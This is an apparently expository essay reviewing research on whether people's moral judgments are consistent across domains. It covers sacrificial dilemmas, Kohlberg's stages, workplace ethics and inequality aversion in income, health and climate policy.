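Kahane and colleagues asked 190 Americans four questions, including whether well-off people have a duty to help the poor in developing countries and whether we should make sacrifices now to prevent climate change. Agreement with these views had effectively no correlation (-0.03) with how wrong people found the killings in the dilemmas.

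The four views did correlate with one another, however, at between 0.23 and 0.44 for each pair, although one question was about climate and the others were mostly about poverty. Together they correlated at 0.49 with how much of an imaginary $100 bonus people said they would give to charity. So concern for distant people seems to carry over between issues, but it doesn't predict whether someone would push a man off a bridge. Opinions on real-life harms (abortion, torture, eating meat and painful experiments on animals) were too weakly related for the researchers to combine into one score.

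The researchers then gave 232 other people seven cases that stated which option would do more good, because some earlier participants might have cared about everyone equally but doubted that aid works. In one, a person can give to a charity that saves one life at home or to one that saves more lives abroad. The correlation with the sacrificial dilemmas was still only -0.04.

That figure combines two results. People who found the sacrifices less wrong were slightly more willing to put the greater good ahead of family or country (a correlation of 0.16), though the link was no longer clear after controlling for psychopathy. They were no more likely to think that people should give up their own comforts for strangers. One explanation is that callous people feel less attached to their families, so they find it easier to be impartial when they don't have to give anything up.

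*Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) concludes that people can be utilitarian in two separate ways, and introduces the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to measure both. "Instrumental harm" is the willingness to harm innocent people when this leads to a better result. "Impartial beneficence" is the belief that we should promote everyone's wellbeing equally, even when this requires great personal sacrifice.

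Scores on impartial beneficence and instrumental harm were independent among ordinary people. Those with more empathy and more concern for future generations scored higher on impartial beneficence but lower on instrumental harm. More religious people also scored higher on impartial beneficence, while people higher in psychopathy scored higher on instrumental harm.

In a sample of moral philosophers, however, the two were closely related. Someone who has studied utilitarianism knows that both follow from the same principle, and may accept or reject them together. This resembles Converse's finding that political opinions are more strongly correlated among people who have learned which ones usually go together. A philosopher's answer about the footbridge might therefore help predict their views on foreign aid, though Ruth's probably wouldn't help predict hers.

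Kahane and colleagues also warn against simply asking people whether they believe in maximising happiness. Many people like that idea in the abstract but also accept rules that conflict with it, so their judgments about particular cases may follow the rules.

### Two people who give the same answer for different reasons

Conventional scoring treats accepting a sacrifice as the opposite of rejecting it, so a person who cares more about consequences gets the same score as a person who minds killing less. Process dissociation, which Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski introduced to moral psychology in 2013, is designed to distinguish these two people. It requires both dilemmas in which the harm would prevent something much worse and dilemmas in which it would achieve very little.

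The method assumes that concern for consequences decides a person's answer with probability U. When it doesn't, aversion to harm decides with probability D. When neither does, the person accepts the harm. If the harm would achieve little, both concerns speak against it, and the person rejects it with probability U + (1 - U) × D. If the harm would prevent something much worse, only the aversion to harm leads to a rejection, so the probability is (1 - U) × D. Subtracting the second from the first leaves U:

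U = (share of pointless harms rejected) - (share of worthwhile harms rejected)

D = (share of worthwhile harms rejected) / (1 - U)

If Eva and Finn both reject 40% of the worthwhile harms, they look equally utilitarian on the usual dilemmas, even if Eva rejects 90% of the pointless harms and Finn rejects only 50%.

| | Worthwhile harms rejected | Pointless harms rejected | U (consequences) | D (aversion to harm) |
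|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 40% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Finn | 40% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.44 |

Eva dislikes harming people but often decides that the result is worth it. Finn minds harming people less and hardly cares what the harm achieves. We would expect Finn to be more lenient about false expense claims.

Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues (2018), in *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good*, used process dissociation to answer Kahane and colleagues. They replicated many of the earlier results with conventional scoring, but process dissociation revealed that people with antisocial traits had a weaker aversion to harm and no stronger concern for consequences. They also found evidence that ordinary people who accept the sacrifices do so partly because they want to minimise harm. Patil et al. (2021) found that people who reason better lean more towards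 utilitarian answers but are no more or less concerned about harm. Aversion to harm and concern for consequences therefore seem to have different sources.

The disagreement is partly about what "utilitarian" means. Conway and colleagues call a judgment utilitarian if it favours the greater good, whatever the person's motives, while Kahane and colleagues reserve the word for people with an impartial concern for everyone. The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* similarly argues, about Helzer and colleagues' results, that people can answer dilemmas consistently without sharing the reasons of utilitarian philosophers.

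Process dissociation also shows how a correlation of zero can be misleading. Suppose people who care about strangers pay more attention to consequences and are also more averse to harm. Attention to consequences makes them more likely to accept a sacrifice, but aversion to harm makes them less likely to, so their concern for strangers might not show up in their answers. Bostyn et al. (2021) found this kind of pattern with another trait. People who distinguished more sharply between causing harm and allowing it scored higher on both tendencies.

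Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026), in *Norm conflicts and morality*, point out a problem with the method. Refusing to harm someone in a standard dilemma always means doing nothing, so a person who dislikes acting in general can look like a person with firm principles. A later version of the method estimates this reluctance separately. But it still assumes that concern for consequences always decides the answer when it conflicts with a person's principles, and that each of these concerns has the same strength in every type of dilemma. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer had already found that the second assumption is wrong, and they propose a model in which people can feel torn and skip the question.

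They also describe a position between the two camps, that people who accept the sacrifice sincerely want to minimise harm in that situation but don't extend this concern to strangers elsewhere. This seems to fit the evidence best, because it explains both why Conway and colleagues found a moral motive in the dilemmas and why Kahane and colleagues found no link with views on poverty. So even if Ruth sincerely cares about consequences in one kind of case, that concern may not carry over to another.

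### An effect that most people share

DeScioli and colleagues covered a much wider range of topics. They asked 151 students to rate, from 0 to 100, how wrong twelve offences were, including theft, cheating in an exam, cannibalism and burning a flag. Each offence came in two versions, one in which the person actively did it and one in which the person let it happen. For example, one man pays a masseuse for sex, while another gives her a tip and doesn't stop her when she begins.

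| | Active version | Passive version |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | 20.0 | 11.8 |
| Cannibalism | 18.0 | 11.2 |
| Flag burning | 11.6 | 6.9 |
| Theft | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| Marijuana use | 4.9 | 3.3 |

On average, students judged the passive version less harshly for all twelve offences, though the difference for marijuana could have been due to chance. This difference, called the omission effect, partly depended on the order of the questions. When students rated the active versions first, there was no clear effect for four offences, perhaps because they wanted to be consistent with their earlier ratings.

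DeScioli and colleagues also tested whether people judge an offence less harshly when it is a by-product of pursuing a goal than when it is a means to that goal. The ratings showed this difference for only about half of the offences. But when people had to say which version was worse, most chose the means version for every offence, with majorities ranging from 58% for group sex to 92% for pollution.

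They conclude that people probably use one mental system to judge many kinds of wrongdoing. That may be right, but individuals could still be inconsistent from one kind to another. Suppose half of the students excused omissions only for theft and injury, and the other half only for cannibalism and flag burning. All four averages would show the omission effect, even though no student who excused passive theft would excuse passive flag burning.

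The students' answers varied enough to allow for differences like this. For theft, the gap between the two versions averaged 4.9 points, with a standard deviation of about 8. For injury, it averaged 8.2, with a standard deviation of about 10. Some of that variation is noise. The rest could come from some people excusing omissions of every kind, or from different people excusing different kinds. We could tell which only from the correlation between people's gaps for different offences.

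The opposite mistake is also possible. If every student had taken five points off for every omission, each would have been perfectly consistent, but there would have been no differences between students to correlate.

### The same question answered in another way

People may express different preferences on the same topic depending on how they have to answer. In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, Lemli and Landy (2025) asked people to compare programmes for treating an invented cancer. In each of nine pairs, one programme saved a larger share of patients, while the other spared them a symptom such as chest pain or migraine.

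Some participants chose which programme was more ethical to fund, and others rated how ethical each one was. A third group did a matching task, in which they filled in a missing survival rate to make the two programmes equally ethical. Suppose programme A saves 50% of patients, and programme B saves 45% and prevents migraines. Someone who says that A would need to save 60% to be as ethical as B must prefer B when A saves only 50%.

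People favoured the programme that saved more lives 57% of the time when choosing, 62% when rating and 85% in the matching task. Lemli and Landy think that having to fill in a number makes people concentrate on numbers, while choosing and rating lead them to give more weight to vivid details such as pain.

They then had 138 students do the matching task and one of the other two, at least 13 days apart. Depending on the pair of programmes, 40% to 51% of the students who expressed a preference both times preferred a different programme the second time. On average, their two preferences agreed about 55% of the time, compared with about 50% if the answers had been unrelated. So one of Ruth's answers about a treatment might hardly predict her other answer about it.

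Some of these reversals must be noise, but we can't tell how many because nobody did the same task twice. The pairs were also meant to be difficult, so people may not have had firm views about them. But noise alone wouldn't explain why 29% of the preferences moved towards saving more lives in the matching task and only 17% moved the other way. Students who did better on a short reasoning test showed fewer of the expected reversals (a correlation of -0.25), so careful thought may reduce them a little.

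Preferences also depend on whether people see the options together. In a third study, people who rated two programmes side by side favoured the one that saved more lives, while those who saw one programme at a time rated both kinds about equally. A survival rate is hard to judge on its own, but anyone can imagine being in pain. Only 126 people remained after about half of the participants failed a comprehension check, but the results were much the same with everyone included.

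These effects complicate any comparison between domains. Researchers might ask Ruth to choose between kidney patients and then ask her how many jobs would justify two more years of pollution. Her answers could seem to follow different priorities because she had to make a choice in the first case and give a number in the second.

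## The same person in medical, environmental and workplace cases

The most direct way to test whether Ruth's choice about the kidney helps predict her other two choices would be to give many people cases from a hospital, a polluting factory and an office, and see which answers are correlated. No published study appears to have done this. Researchers have compared some pairs of settings, but not always in the same people. One group compared how the same people reason about a stolen drug and about business decisions. Another compared how medical and business people see the same values. A third study, by a single researcher, tested whether general moral traits predict answers to workplace dilemmas. The biggest gap is the environment, because nobody seems to have compared the same people's judgments about the environment with their judgments about medicine or work.

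### Reasons in Kohlberg's dilemmas and in business

Kohlberg's claim that people reason the same way about very different dilemmas rests mainly on his own test. An interviewer presents dilemmas such as the one about the stolen drug and asks what the person in the story should do and why. Scorers use a manual to match the reasons to stages. Roughly, people at stage 2 think about self-interest and fair exchange, people at stage 3 about being good to those close to them, and people at stage 4 about laws and what society needs.

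Anne Colby and Kohlberg reported that 67% of judgments were at a person's main stage and 99% were at that stage or an adjacent one. Wark's *Real-Life Moral Judgment* (1996) cites their finding that 91% of participants stayed at the same or an adjacent stage across all nine dilemmas on the test.

The adjacent-stage standard is fairly easy to meet, though. Suppose 50% of all judgments in a group of adults are at stage 3 and 40% are at stage 4, and nobody leans towards either stage more than anyone else does. On average, 90% of each person's judgments would still fall at two adjacent stages, even though one answer wouldn't help us predict that person's next one. Kohlberg's main sample ranged from boys of ten to men in their thirties, so their stages varied more than in this example and their consistency means more. But much of that consistency may be due to age. A ten-year-old probably reasons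 more simply than a thirty-year-old about almost everything, which doesn't help us tell two adults apart.

Dennis Krebs and his colleagues used the same scoring manual with different dilemmas. In one experiment, forty people answered two of Kohlberg's dilemmas and two about business decisions. Half addressed their answers to a business audience and half to a philosophical one. On average, people reasoned at a higher stage about Kohlberg's dilemmas than about the business ones. For one business dilemma, people addressing a business audience tended to reason by the norms of business, while the others treated the case as a philosophical problem. Both groups reasoned at a low stage about the other business dilemma.

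In the same experiment, people who made more selfish choices in the business dilemmas reasoned at lower stages about those dilemmas, but their stage on Kohlberg's test didn't clearly predict their choices. The experiment had only forty people, though, and a study of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about half the time.

Wark and Krebs then asked people to judge Kohlberg's dilemmas and two real ones that the participants described themselves, one personal and one impersonal. People mostly reasoned between stages 3 and 4 or higher about Kohlberg's dilemmas and impersonal issues such as abortion or capital punishment. They used stage 3 reasoning for personal dilemmas about helping someone or being loyal. For personal dilemmas about temptation or other people's wrongdoing, which would include Ruth's colleague with the false expenses, they used stage 2 or a mixture of stages 2 and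 3.

They scored each judgment on a nine-step scale that includes half-stages (stage 1, stage 1/2, stage 2 and so on). Wark reports that 85% of participants made judgments spanning three to six steps, and 25% made judgments spanning five or more.

Part of the disagreement with Kohlberg is about what counts as consistent. If a person's judgments are at stages 3, 3/4 and 4, they span three steps, but Colby and Kohlberg would still call that person consistent because stages 3 and 4 are adjacent. A person whose judgments span five steps, from stage 2 to stage 4, is inconsistent by either standard. The rest probably comes from the choice of dilemmas, since Kohlberg's are all hypothetical and about strangers. Wark adds that Kohlberg's scoring system may exaggerate consistency.

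If people repeatedly drop to a lower stage in the same kinds of case, such as stage 2 for business, it seems better to treat the drop as part of how they judge those cases. A defender of Kohlberg could reply that they are just performing below their ability, but random lapses should occur in every kind of case. Kohlberg thought that each new stage replaces the previous one, so adults should have no lower stage to fall back on. Wark thinks the evidence favours the view that people keep their earlier ways of reasoning and use them for some dilemmas. If so, Ruth's reasoning about kidneys would show how well she can reason, but not how she will reason about her colleague.

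These results are mostly about levels, and how people rank relative to one another could be more stable. Research on real-life dilemmas has found that people who reason at higher stages about Kohlberg's dilemmas also tend to reason at higher stages about real ones.

People can also look more consistent than they are because they keep meeting the same kind of problem. The psychologist Carol Gilligan argued that women tend to see moral problems in terms of care, and men in terms of justice. When she and Jane Attanucci asked people about dilemmas from their own lives, most leaned clearly towards one or the other, but each person had described a different dilemma. In Wark and Krebs's study, five times as many women as men described personal dilemmas about helping or loyalty, and these led both men and women to talk more about care. The difference between the sexes disappeared once Wark and Krebs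 controlled for the type of dilemma. No participant saw every dilemma mainly in terms of care or mainly in terms of justice, and only 8.5% had the same score on all three types of dilemma.

Wark avoided this problem by giving 60 students descriptions of the same six dilemmas and asking what issues each involved. The answers depended on both the dilemma and the student, though not on the student's sex. So a person's way of seeing dilemmas seems to carry over partly from one to another, but it doesn't fully determine how they see each one.

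### The same values in a hospital and a bank

Christen, Ineichen and Tanner (2014), in *How “moral” are the principles of biomedical ethics?*, tested a claim by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress about the four principles on which their medical ethics textbook rests: respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just. Beauchamp and Childress think these principles come from a common morality, which everyone committed to morality shares. If so, people should see the principles as clearly moral in a bank as well as a hospital.

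The researchers ran two online surveys in Switzerland, one on medicine with 317 people and one on business and finance with 247. Most participants were students, and under a third of each group had work experience in the field. Each survey covered 14 values, of which eight appeared in both. Participants rated each value on four six-point scales: moral to non-moral, community-oriented to self-oriented, cooperative to competitive, and focused on the act itself to focused on its consequences. The survey described a value as moral if it is meant to be valid for everyone and makes actions right or wrong.

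The table shows the statistically significant differences on the first three scales, which are the ones the researchers compared across the two settings.

| | Less moral in medicine | More self-oriented in medicine | More competitive in medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Reputation | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Loyalty | 0.29 | none | none |
| Responsibility | none | 0.33 | none |
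| Performance | none | none | 0.38 |
| Respect, integrity, professionalism | none | none | none |

Fifteen of the 24 comparisons showed no significant difference. Respect, loyalty and responsibility were among the most moral values in both surveys, and reputation and performance were among the least. Surprisingly, people saw avoiding harm as less moral in medicine, where it is supposed to be a basic principle, than in business. Christen and colleagues suggest that medical training teaches people that harm can be justified, since surgery and vaccination both injure the patient a little, while harming a client in business seems wrong.

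Another possible explanation is that people were rating different things. Each value came with three examples, which the researchers adapted to the setting. In the medical survey, one example of avoiding harm was refusing risky interventions that probably won't work. A medical student might regard this as a technical judgment and still think hurting people is equally wrong in a hospital and a bank.

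The design also can't show how consistent individuals are, because each person rated values in only one setting. The people in the two surveys may also have differed. For instance, 72% of the medical group were women, compared with 54% of the business group. Even if the setting caused the whole difference, the averages wouldn't show whether it changed how people ranked relative to one another. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same students about both settings.

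### General values and health apps

*Does Domain Change the Opinion of Individuals on Human Values?* (Obie, Shahin and colleagues, 2021) compared the same people's values in two domains, but it included only eight people, four men and four women who all used health apps. They ranked ten statements about life in general and ten about health apps. The general statements came from a questionnaire based on Schwartz's ten basic values. The health app statements, one for each value, came from complaints in app reviews.

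Obie and colleagues then used Q-methodology, which groups people who rank the statements similarly. They found three groups for the general statements and two for the health statements. The first general group, for example, valued fun, success and independence, while one of the health groups valued security, reputation and honesty. They conclude that designers should consider the setting when they ask users about their values.

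That may be good advice, but the change in groups isn't strong evidence that anyone's values changed. The number of groups depends partly on the researchers' rules for which groups to keep. The general and health statements also don't match closely. The general statement for achievement is about wanting people to admire what one does, while the health statement comes from a parent who spent most of a day trying and failing to print a daughter's immunisation record. Someone could care little about admiration but think getting the record is very important.

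Correlating each person's two rankings would be more useful for predicting individuals, but it would be difficult with so few statements. If a person ranks ten values twice, the rankings have to correlate at about 0.63 before the usual test can distinguish them from unrelated ones, so we could easily miss a real but moderate similarity between someone's general values and their values in health.

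### Predicting what a patient wants

Many people write an advance directive, a document with instructions for how doctors should treat them if they can no longer decide for themselves. It may contain a general instruction, such as not to prolong life when there is no hope of recovery, and doctors then have to work out whether this rules out a specific treatment, such as a feeding tube. In 1992, Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues compared seriously ill patients' general instructions with their wishes about specific treatments and found that the instructions predicted those wishes poorly.

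This is a reason for caution about predicting a choice from broad values, because here both the instruction and the choice are about the same person's medical care. One problem is that a general instruction leaves a lot open. Two patients who both reject treatment without hope may disagree about how small a chance counts as hope, or whether a feeding tube is treatment or just food.

Specific choices can be more informative, but sometimes only in one direction. Suppose that, for a certain illness, 70 out of 100 patients would refuse resuscitation and 20 would refuse antibiotics, all of whom would also refuse resuscitation. The correlation between the two refusals would be only 0.33, but we could predict with certainty that a patient who refuses antibiotics also refuses resuscitation. A patient who refuses resuscitation would have just a 29% chance of refusing antibiotics.

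Moral judgments can work in the same way. If Ruth would report a colleague for a false claim of £20, she would almost certainly report one for £2,000, but the reverse is much less certain. Extreme answers like her £20 one may therefore be worth looking for, because they can predict that person's answers in many other cases even when the overall correlation is low.

### Predicting answers to workplace dilemmas

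In *An Empirical Investigation of the Relationship Between Moral Character, Character Strengths, Virtues*, McPherson (2022) tested how well general moral traits predict what people say they would do at work. McPherson wrote 14 situations based on interviews and focus groups, mostly with managers. The situations involved problems such as paying suppliers late, giving jobs to friends and selling customers insurance they don't need. Each had six possible responses, of which four reflected care, fairness, loyalty or authority, one was unethical, and one avoided making a decision. A sample of 320 people rated how much each response was like them.

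We can also use these ratings to check how consistent people are within a single setting. McPherson reports the reliability of each kind of response over the 14 situations, from which we can calculate the average correlation between two situations.

| Kind of response | Reliability over 14 situations | Implied correlation between two situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| Avoiding a decision | 0.73 | 0.16 |
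| Fairness | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Authority | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| Care | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Loyalty | 0.23 | 0.02 |

People who favoured the loyal response in one situation were hardly more likely than others to favour it in another, even though both situations had the same setting and were meant to involve the same concern. The responses may not have measured loyalty very well, since being loyal to one's team and being loyal to one's employer can require opposite things. Willingness to do something unethical was more consistent across situations, but the correlation was still only 0.23, which means that someone more willing than most in one situation has a 57% chance of being more willing than most in another.

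The best predictor of the unethical responses was honesty-humility, one of six broad traits in the HEXACO personality model. It covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. People's scores on it correlated at -0.64 with their endorsement of the unethical responses, which explains 41% of the variance. Someone who scores higher than most people on honesty-humility therefore has a 72% chance of endorsing those responses less than most people do. The five moral foundations together explained 18.8% of the variance, which corresponds to a 64% chance of correctly predicting whether someone endorses the responses more or less than most people do.

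Care and loyalty accounted for most of the foundations' contribution. People who cared more about avoiding harm were less willing to choose the unethical responses (a correlation of -0.31), while those who valued loyalty more were slightly more willing (0.22). Adding all five foundations into a general moral score would hide these opposite relationships.

The foundations predicted the ethical responses better. Three of them explained 17% of the variance in how much people endorsed the caring and fair responses, compared with 10% for honesty-humility. However, McPherson wrote those responses to match the foundations, so this result partly reflects the similarity between the two measures.

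The result for honesty-humility has a similar weakness, because that scale asks about things like theft and bribery, which makes it closer to the workplace dilemmas than its name suggests. When Kahane and colleagues compared leniency about business misconduct with a very different measure, willingness to kill one person to save others, they found a correlation of only 0.25. McPherson's participants also described themselves in both parts of the study, so anyone who wanted to look good could do so in both.

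Nine of the best predictors together explained 52% of the variance in unethical responses. They would probably explain less for new people, since McPherson chose them using the same data. What people say they would do can also differ from what they think they ought to do. An employee may think it right to report a dishonest manager and still admit that they would probably keep quiet.

People can have more than one role at work, and their judgments may depend on which role they have in mind. In experiments published in 2012, Keith Leavitt and colleagues studied people with two such roles, including US Army medics, who are both soldiers and medical workers. Medics who were subtly reminded of being soldiers were more willing to put a price on a human life than those subtly reminded of being medics.

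This avoids one weakness of comparing medical students with economics students, because all the participants belonged to both occupations. But it still compares the averages of two groups, so we can't tell whether the medics who were most reluctant as soldiers would also have been most reluctant as medics. If roles do change people's judgments, we might better predict how Ruth will act in the office by asking her questions that make her think of herself as an employee rather than as a patient or a voter.

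### The missing environmental comparison

Environmental questions usually appear in studies of other topics. Kahane and colleagues asked about sacrifices to prevent climate change, but compared the answers mainly with views on global poverty. Sheikh and colleagues studied refusals to trade across a wide range of issues, but not in cases like Ruth's. Other researchers have compared concern for equality in health and in income, or cooperation in economic games with attitudes to the climate. None of these studies directly shows whether people who are lenient about a polluting factory are also lenient about a dishonest colleague.

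A study that filled this gap should also vary the conflict in each setting, because otherwise a correlation would be hard to interpret. Some cases in all three settings could set the greatest total benefit against the longest wait. A hospital would choose between the patient who would gain more years of life and the one who has waited longer. An employer would choose between the most able candidate for promotion and the one who was next in line. A council with money to clean up one river would choose between the river that more people use and the one whose residents have waited longer. Other cases could set honesty against compassion.

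If people have a general view about waiting, those who favour the patient who has waited longer should also tend to favour the employee and the residents who have waited longer. If their views depend mainly on the setting, their answer about waiting in the hospital should be more closely related to their other answers about hospitals than to their answers about waiting elsewhere. With 400 participants, researchers could estimate a correlation of 0.30 to within about 0.09. To tell a real difference between settings from the ordinary instability of people's answers, they would need to include several cases of each kind and repeat some a week or so later.

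## Concern for equality in income, health and climate policy

Equality is one of the few moral concerns that researchers have measured in much the same way in several domains. Economists ask people how much of a good they would give up, for themselves or for society, to have the rest spread more evenly, and call this willingness inequality aversion. Governments could use these measurements to choose between a policy that raises the average and one that helps the worst off. If people's inequality aversion were the same for every good, one measurement would be enough, and we could predict a person's view of unequal lifespans from their view of unequal incomes.

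### How a choice becomes a number

*Specific egalitarianism?* (Costa-Font and Cowell, 2025) estimated inequality aversion for income and health from two representative surveys in England, conducted in 2016 and 2017 with about 2,000 people each. People chose between two societies for an imaginary grandchild, without knowing whether the grandchild would be among the better or worse off.

*Specific Egalitarianism?* (Costa-Font and Cowell, 2024), the working-paper version, describes the choices in detail. In one, incomes in society A range from £20,000 to £100,000 and average £60,000. Society B is more equal but poorer, with incomes that range from £30,000 to £70,000 and average £50,000.

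Costa-Font and Cowell measure inequality by the coefficient of variation, V, which is the standard deviation of incomes divided by their average, μ. If incomes are spread evenly over each range, V is 0.385 in A and 0.231 in B. Moving from A to B therefore reduces inequality by 40% and average income by 17%. Someone who finds the two societies equally good has an inequality aversion of

γ = ln(μ_A/μ_B) / ln(V_A/V_B) = ln(60/50) / ln(0.385/0.231) ≈ 0.36

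A person with a γ of 0 cares only about the average. At a γ of 1, a 1% cut in inequality is worth as much as a 1% rise in income. Anyone who prefers B must have a γ above 0.36, and anyone who prefers A must have one below it.

A single choice shows whether a person's γ is above or below 0.36, but not by how much. To calculate averages, Costa-Font and Cowell assumed that everyone's γ lies between -10 and 10 and gave each person the midpoint of the range consistent with their choice. A person who prefers B gets (0.36 + 10)/2 = 5.18, and a person who prefers A gets -4.82, even if both found the choice difficult. The average therefore depends mostly on how many people chose the more equal society and on the limits of -10 and 10. With limits of -5 and 5, the same answers would give an average of about 0.8 instead of 1.5.

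### Average concern about income and health

The surveys also included a more direct question, in which people in 2016 rated from 1 to 10 how much they agreed that reducing inequality matters more than improving the total. Costa-Font and Cowell converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Income | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Choices for a grandchild, 2016 | 1.50 | 0.92 |
| Choices for a grandchild with a follow-up choice, 2017 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
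| Direct rating, 2016 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

People were more averse to income inequality than to health inequality by every measure, though the 2017 gap was small enough to be due to chance. The working paper's abstract swaps the two domains, but its tables agree with the published article, which gives average aversion of about 0.8 for health and 0.8 to 1.5 for income. Costa-Font and Cowell trust the 2017 survey more, and lean towards the view that people are about equally averse to inequality in both domains.

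The health choices were also easier than the income choices. None of the health choices in 2016 required people to accept a shorter average life in return for more equality. One, for example, offered lifespans of 60 to 70 years instead of 40 to 80, which is both more equal and five years longer on average. Almost anyone should prefer that, so choosing it shows only that a person's γ is above -0.05. But one of the income choices could identify people with a γ above 1.22. This difference makes the gap between the two averages hard to interpret.

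Hurley, Mentzakis and Walli-Attaei (2020), in *Inequality aversion in income, health, and income-related health*, also found that members of the public were, on average, more averse to inequality in income than in health. But nearly half the participants had very low aversion to health inequality and nearly half had very high aversion, so few were near the average. The English answers were split in a similar way, but most people in that study were assigned a value near 5 or -5, which would produce two groups in any case.

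Hurley and colleagues found even stronger aversion to inequality when poor health went together with low income. A person may therefore care little that some people live longer than others, but object strongly when the longer-lived people are rich.

In *Comparing aversions to outcome inequality and social risk in health and income*, Abásolo and Tsuchiya (2019) asked people in Spain about losses instead. Interviewers described a community of 1,000 people facing a bad year. Respondents chose between everyone losing two weeks' income and 500 random people losing three weeks' income while the rest lost nothing. If a respondent chose the unequal option, the interviewer raised the three-week loss to four weeks, then five, then six. The health questions replaced lost income with weeks of serious illness, followed by a full recovery.

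If the 500 people would each lose three weeks, the community loses 1,500 weeks in total under the unequal option, compared with 2,000 under the equal one. Even so, 39% of the 414 respondents chose the equal option for income, and 21% chose it for illness. If the 500 people would each lose six weeks, the total loss under the unequal option is 3,000 weeks, but 9% still preferred that option for income and 15% for illness.

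Overall, about 62% of people were averse to inequality in income losses and 44% to inequality in illness. Another 46% preferred to have half the community bear all the illness. They may have been thinking of their own odds, since the unequal option gives each person a 50% chance of escaping illness altogether, and people often gamble to avoid a certain loss.

A week of illness isn't necessarily as bad as a week without income, so Abásolo and Tsuchiya also asked people to compare the two. After the researchers converted illness into lost income, people were still more averse to income inequality than to health inequality. The interviews took place in July 2012, during an economic crisis, which may have made unequal incomes seem especially unfair.

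These results are the opposite of what we would expect from Tobin's specific egalitarianism, since health seems a more basic need than income. But Tobin was writing about access to goods such as medical care. Someone can want everyone to have the same access to surgery and still accept unequal lifespans, which also depend on genes and habits. A few weeks of illness with a full recovery may also be too minor to make people treat health as special.

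The results also seem to depend on the method. In *Aversion to Health Inequality* (Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti, 2023), 337 people in the UK allocated resources that determined other people's health. The median person was strongly averse to health inequality, while the median person in the Spanish survey was neutral.

### Whether the same people object to both

Even with exact averages, we couldn't tell whether Ruth's view of unequal incomes predicts her view of unequal health. The Spanish percentages are compatible with almost any answer. The table shows three possibilities, given that 62% of people are averse to income inequality and 44% to health inequality.

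| | Chance of being averse to health inequality, if averse to income inequality | Chance of being averse to health inequality, if not averse to income inequality |
|---|---|---|
| As much overlap as possible | 70% | 0% |
| No relationship | 44% | 44% |
| As little overlap as possible | 10% | 100% |

Abásolo and Tsuchiya asked everyone about both income and health, so their data could show which row is closest to the truth. But their article, like Costa-Font and Cowell's working paper, tests whether people were more averse to inequality in one domain than in the other, and doesn't report a correlation between the two. Hurley and colleagues describe two camps on health, but that doesn't settle the question, because either camp could include many people who strongly object to income inequality.

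Some indirect evidence suggests a link between concern for equality in income and in health. In the direct ratings from 2016, people in England gave more priority to reducing both kinds of inequality if they thought success was due to luck rather than effort. On the scale from 0 to 1, people who attributed success entirely to luck scored about 0.26 higher for income and 0.19 higher for health than those who attributed it entirely to effort. People who avoided risks, and people who felt in control of their lives, also scored somewhat higher in both domains.

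However, these three characteristics can't explain much. If they are unrelated to one another, effects of this size would together produce a correlation of only about 0.05 between concern about income inequality and concern about health inequality. Political views or a general belief in fairness could produce a much stronger correlation.

If researchers calculate the correlation, they will need to account for the order of the questions. In Spain, people who answered the health questions first were more averse to income inequality than people who answered the income questions first. People may carry their concern about unequal health into the income questions, which could make the two views look more closely connected than they are in everyday life.

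### One number for inequality, risk and time

Economic models of climate policy often use a single number, usually written η, to represent a person's attitudes to inequality, risk and the future. This is a stronger assumption than that preferences are correlated across domains.

The number η describes how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If one person has twice the income of another, an extra pound is worth 2^η times as much to the poorer one, which is twice as much when η is 1 and four times as much when η is 2. A high η therefore means strong inequality aversion, though η isn't on the same scale as Costa-Font and Cowell's γ.

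The same η describes risk aversion. If extra money does a person much less good when they are already rich, winning a sum in a bet helps them less than losing the same sum hurts them, so they should turn down more bets.

Finally, η affects how much weight the model gives to people in the future. If they will be richer than we are, an extra pound will do them less good. The standard formula, called the Ramsey rule, gives the rate at which to discount future gains and losses:

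discount rate = δ + η × g

Here g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and δ is the rate at which we discount people's wellbeing just because it comes later. Suppose δ is 1% and g is 2%. The discount rate is then 3% if η is 1, and 5% if η is 2. Climate damage worth £1,000 in 100 years would count as a loss of about £50 today at the lower rate, and about £7 at the higher one.

As long as the economy grows, the model implies that the more someone cares about inequality between rich and poor today, the less they should be willing to spend on preventing future climate damage. Venmans and Groom (2021), in *Social Discounting, Inequality Aversion, and the Environment*, suggest that people who strongly dislike income inequality today, perhaps on the political left, could well reject this conclusion because they also care about future generations.

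In *Siblings, not triplets*, Atkinson, Dietz and colleagues (2009) asked over 3,000 people about risk, income inequality between people in different places, and income inequality over time, to test whether these preferences go together. The three were only weakly correlated. They conclude that evidence about people's attitudes to risk or inequality may be a poor guide to the number to use in the discount rate.

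In *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited*, Kimball, Reck and colleagues (2024) used a 2005 telephone survey of 278 Americans to estimate how strong such correlations are. To measure inequality aversion, they asked, for example, whether $1,000 would make a bigger difference to a family with the respondent's income than $4,000 would to a family with twice that income. Someone who thinks the two amounts would make an equal difference has an η of 2, because 4 is 2². For risk, respondents chose between a safe job and one that might pay more or less. For time, they chose whether to make a necessary purchase now or a year later.

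Of the 278 people, 207 answered the same questions again six months later, which helped Kimball and colleagues separate people's preferences from random error. The table shows the correlations after correcting for this error.

| | Correlation | Chance of being on the same side of the median |
|---|---|---|
| Two measures of risk aversion | 0.87 | 84% |
| Two measures of inequality aversion | 0.84 | 82% |
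| Inequality aversion and risk aversion | about 0.3 | 60% |
| Attitude to time and either of the others | close to 0 | about 50% |

The two measures of inequality aversion were very similar. One compared a family like the respondent's with a family on twice the income, and the other with a family on half the income. Their high correlation shows that people answered such questions fairly consistently, so careless answers probably don't explain the other low correlations. As with any corrected correlation, though, predictions from people's actual answers would be less accurate.

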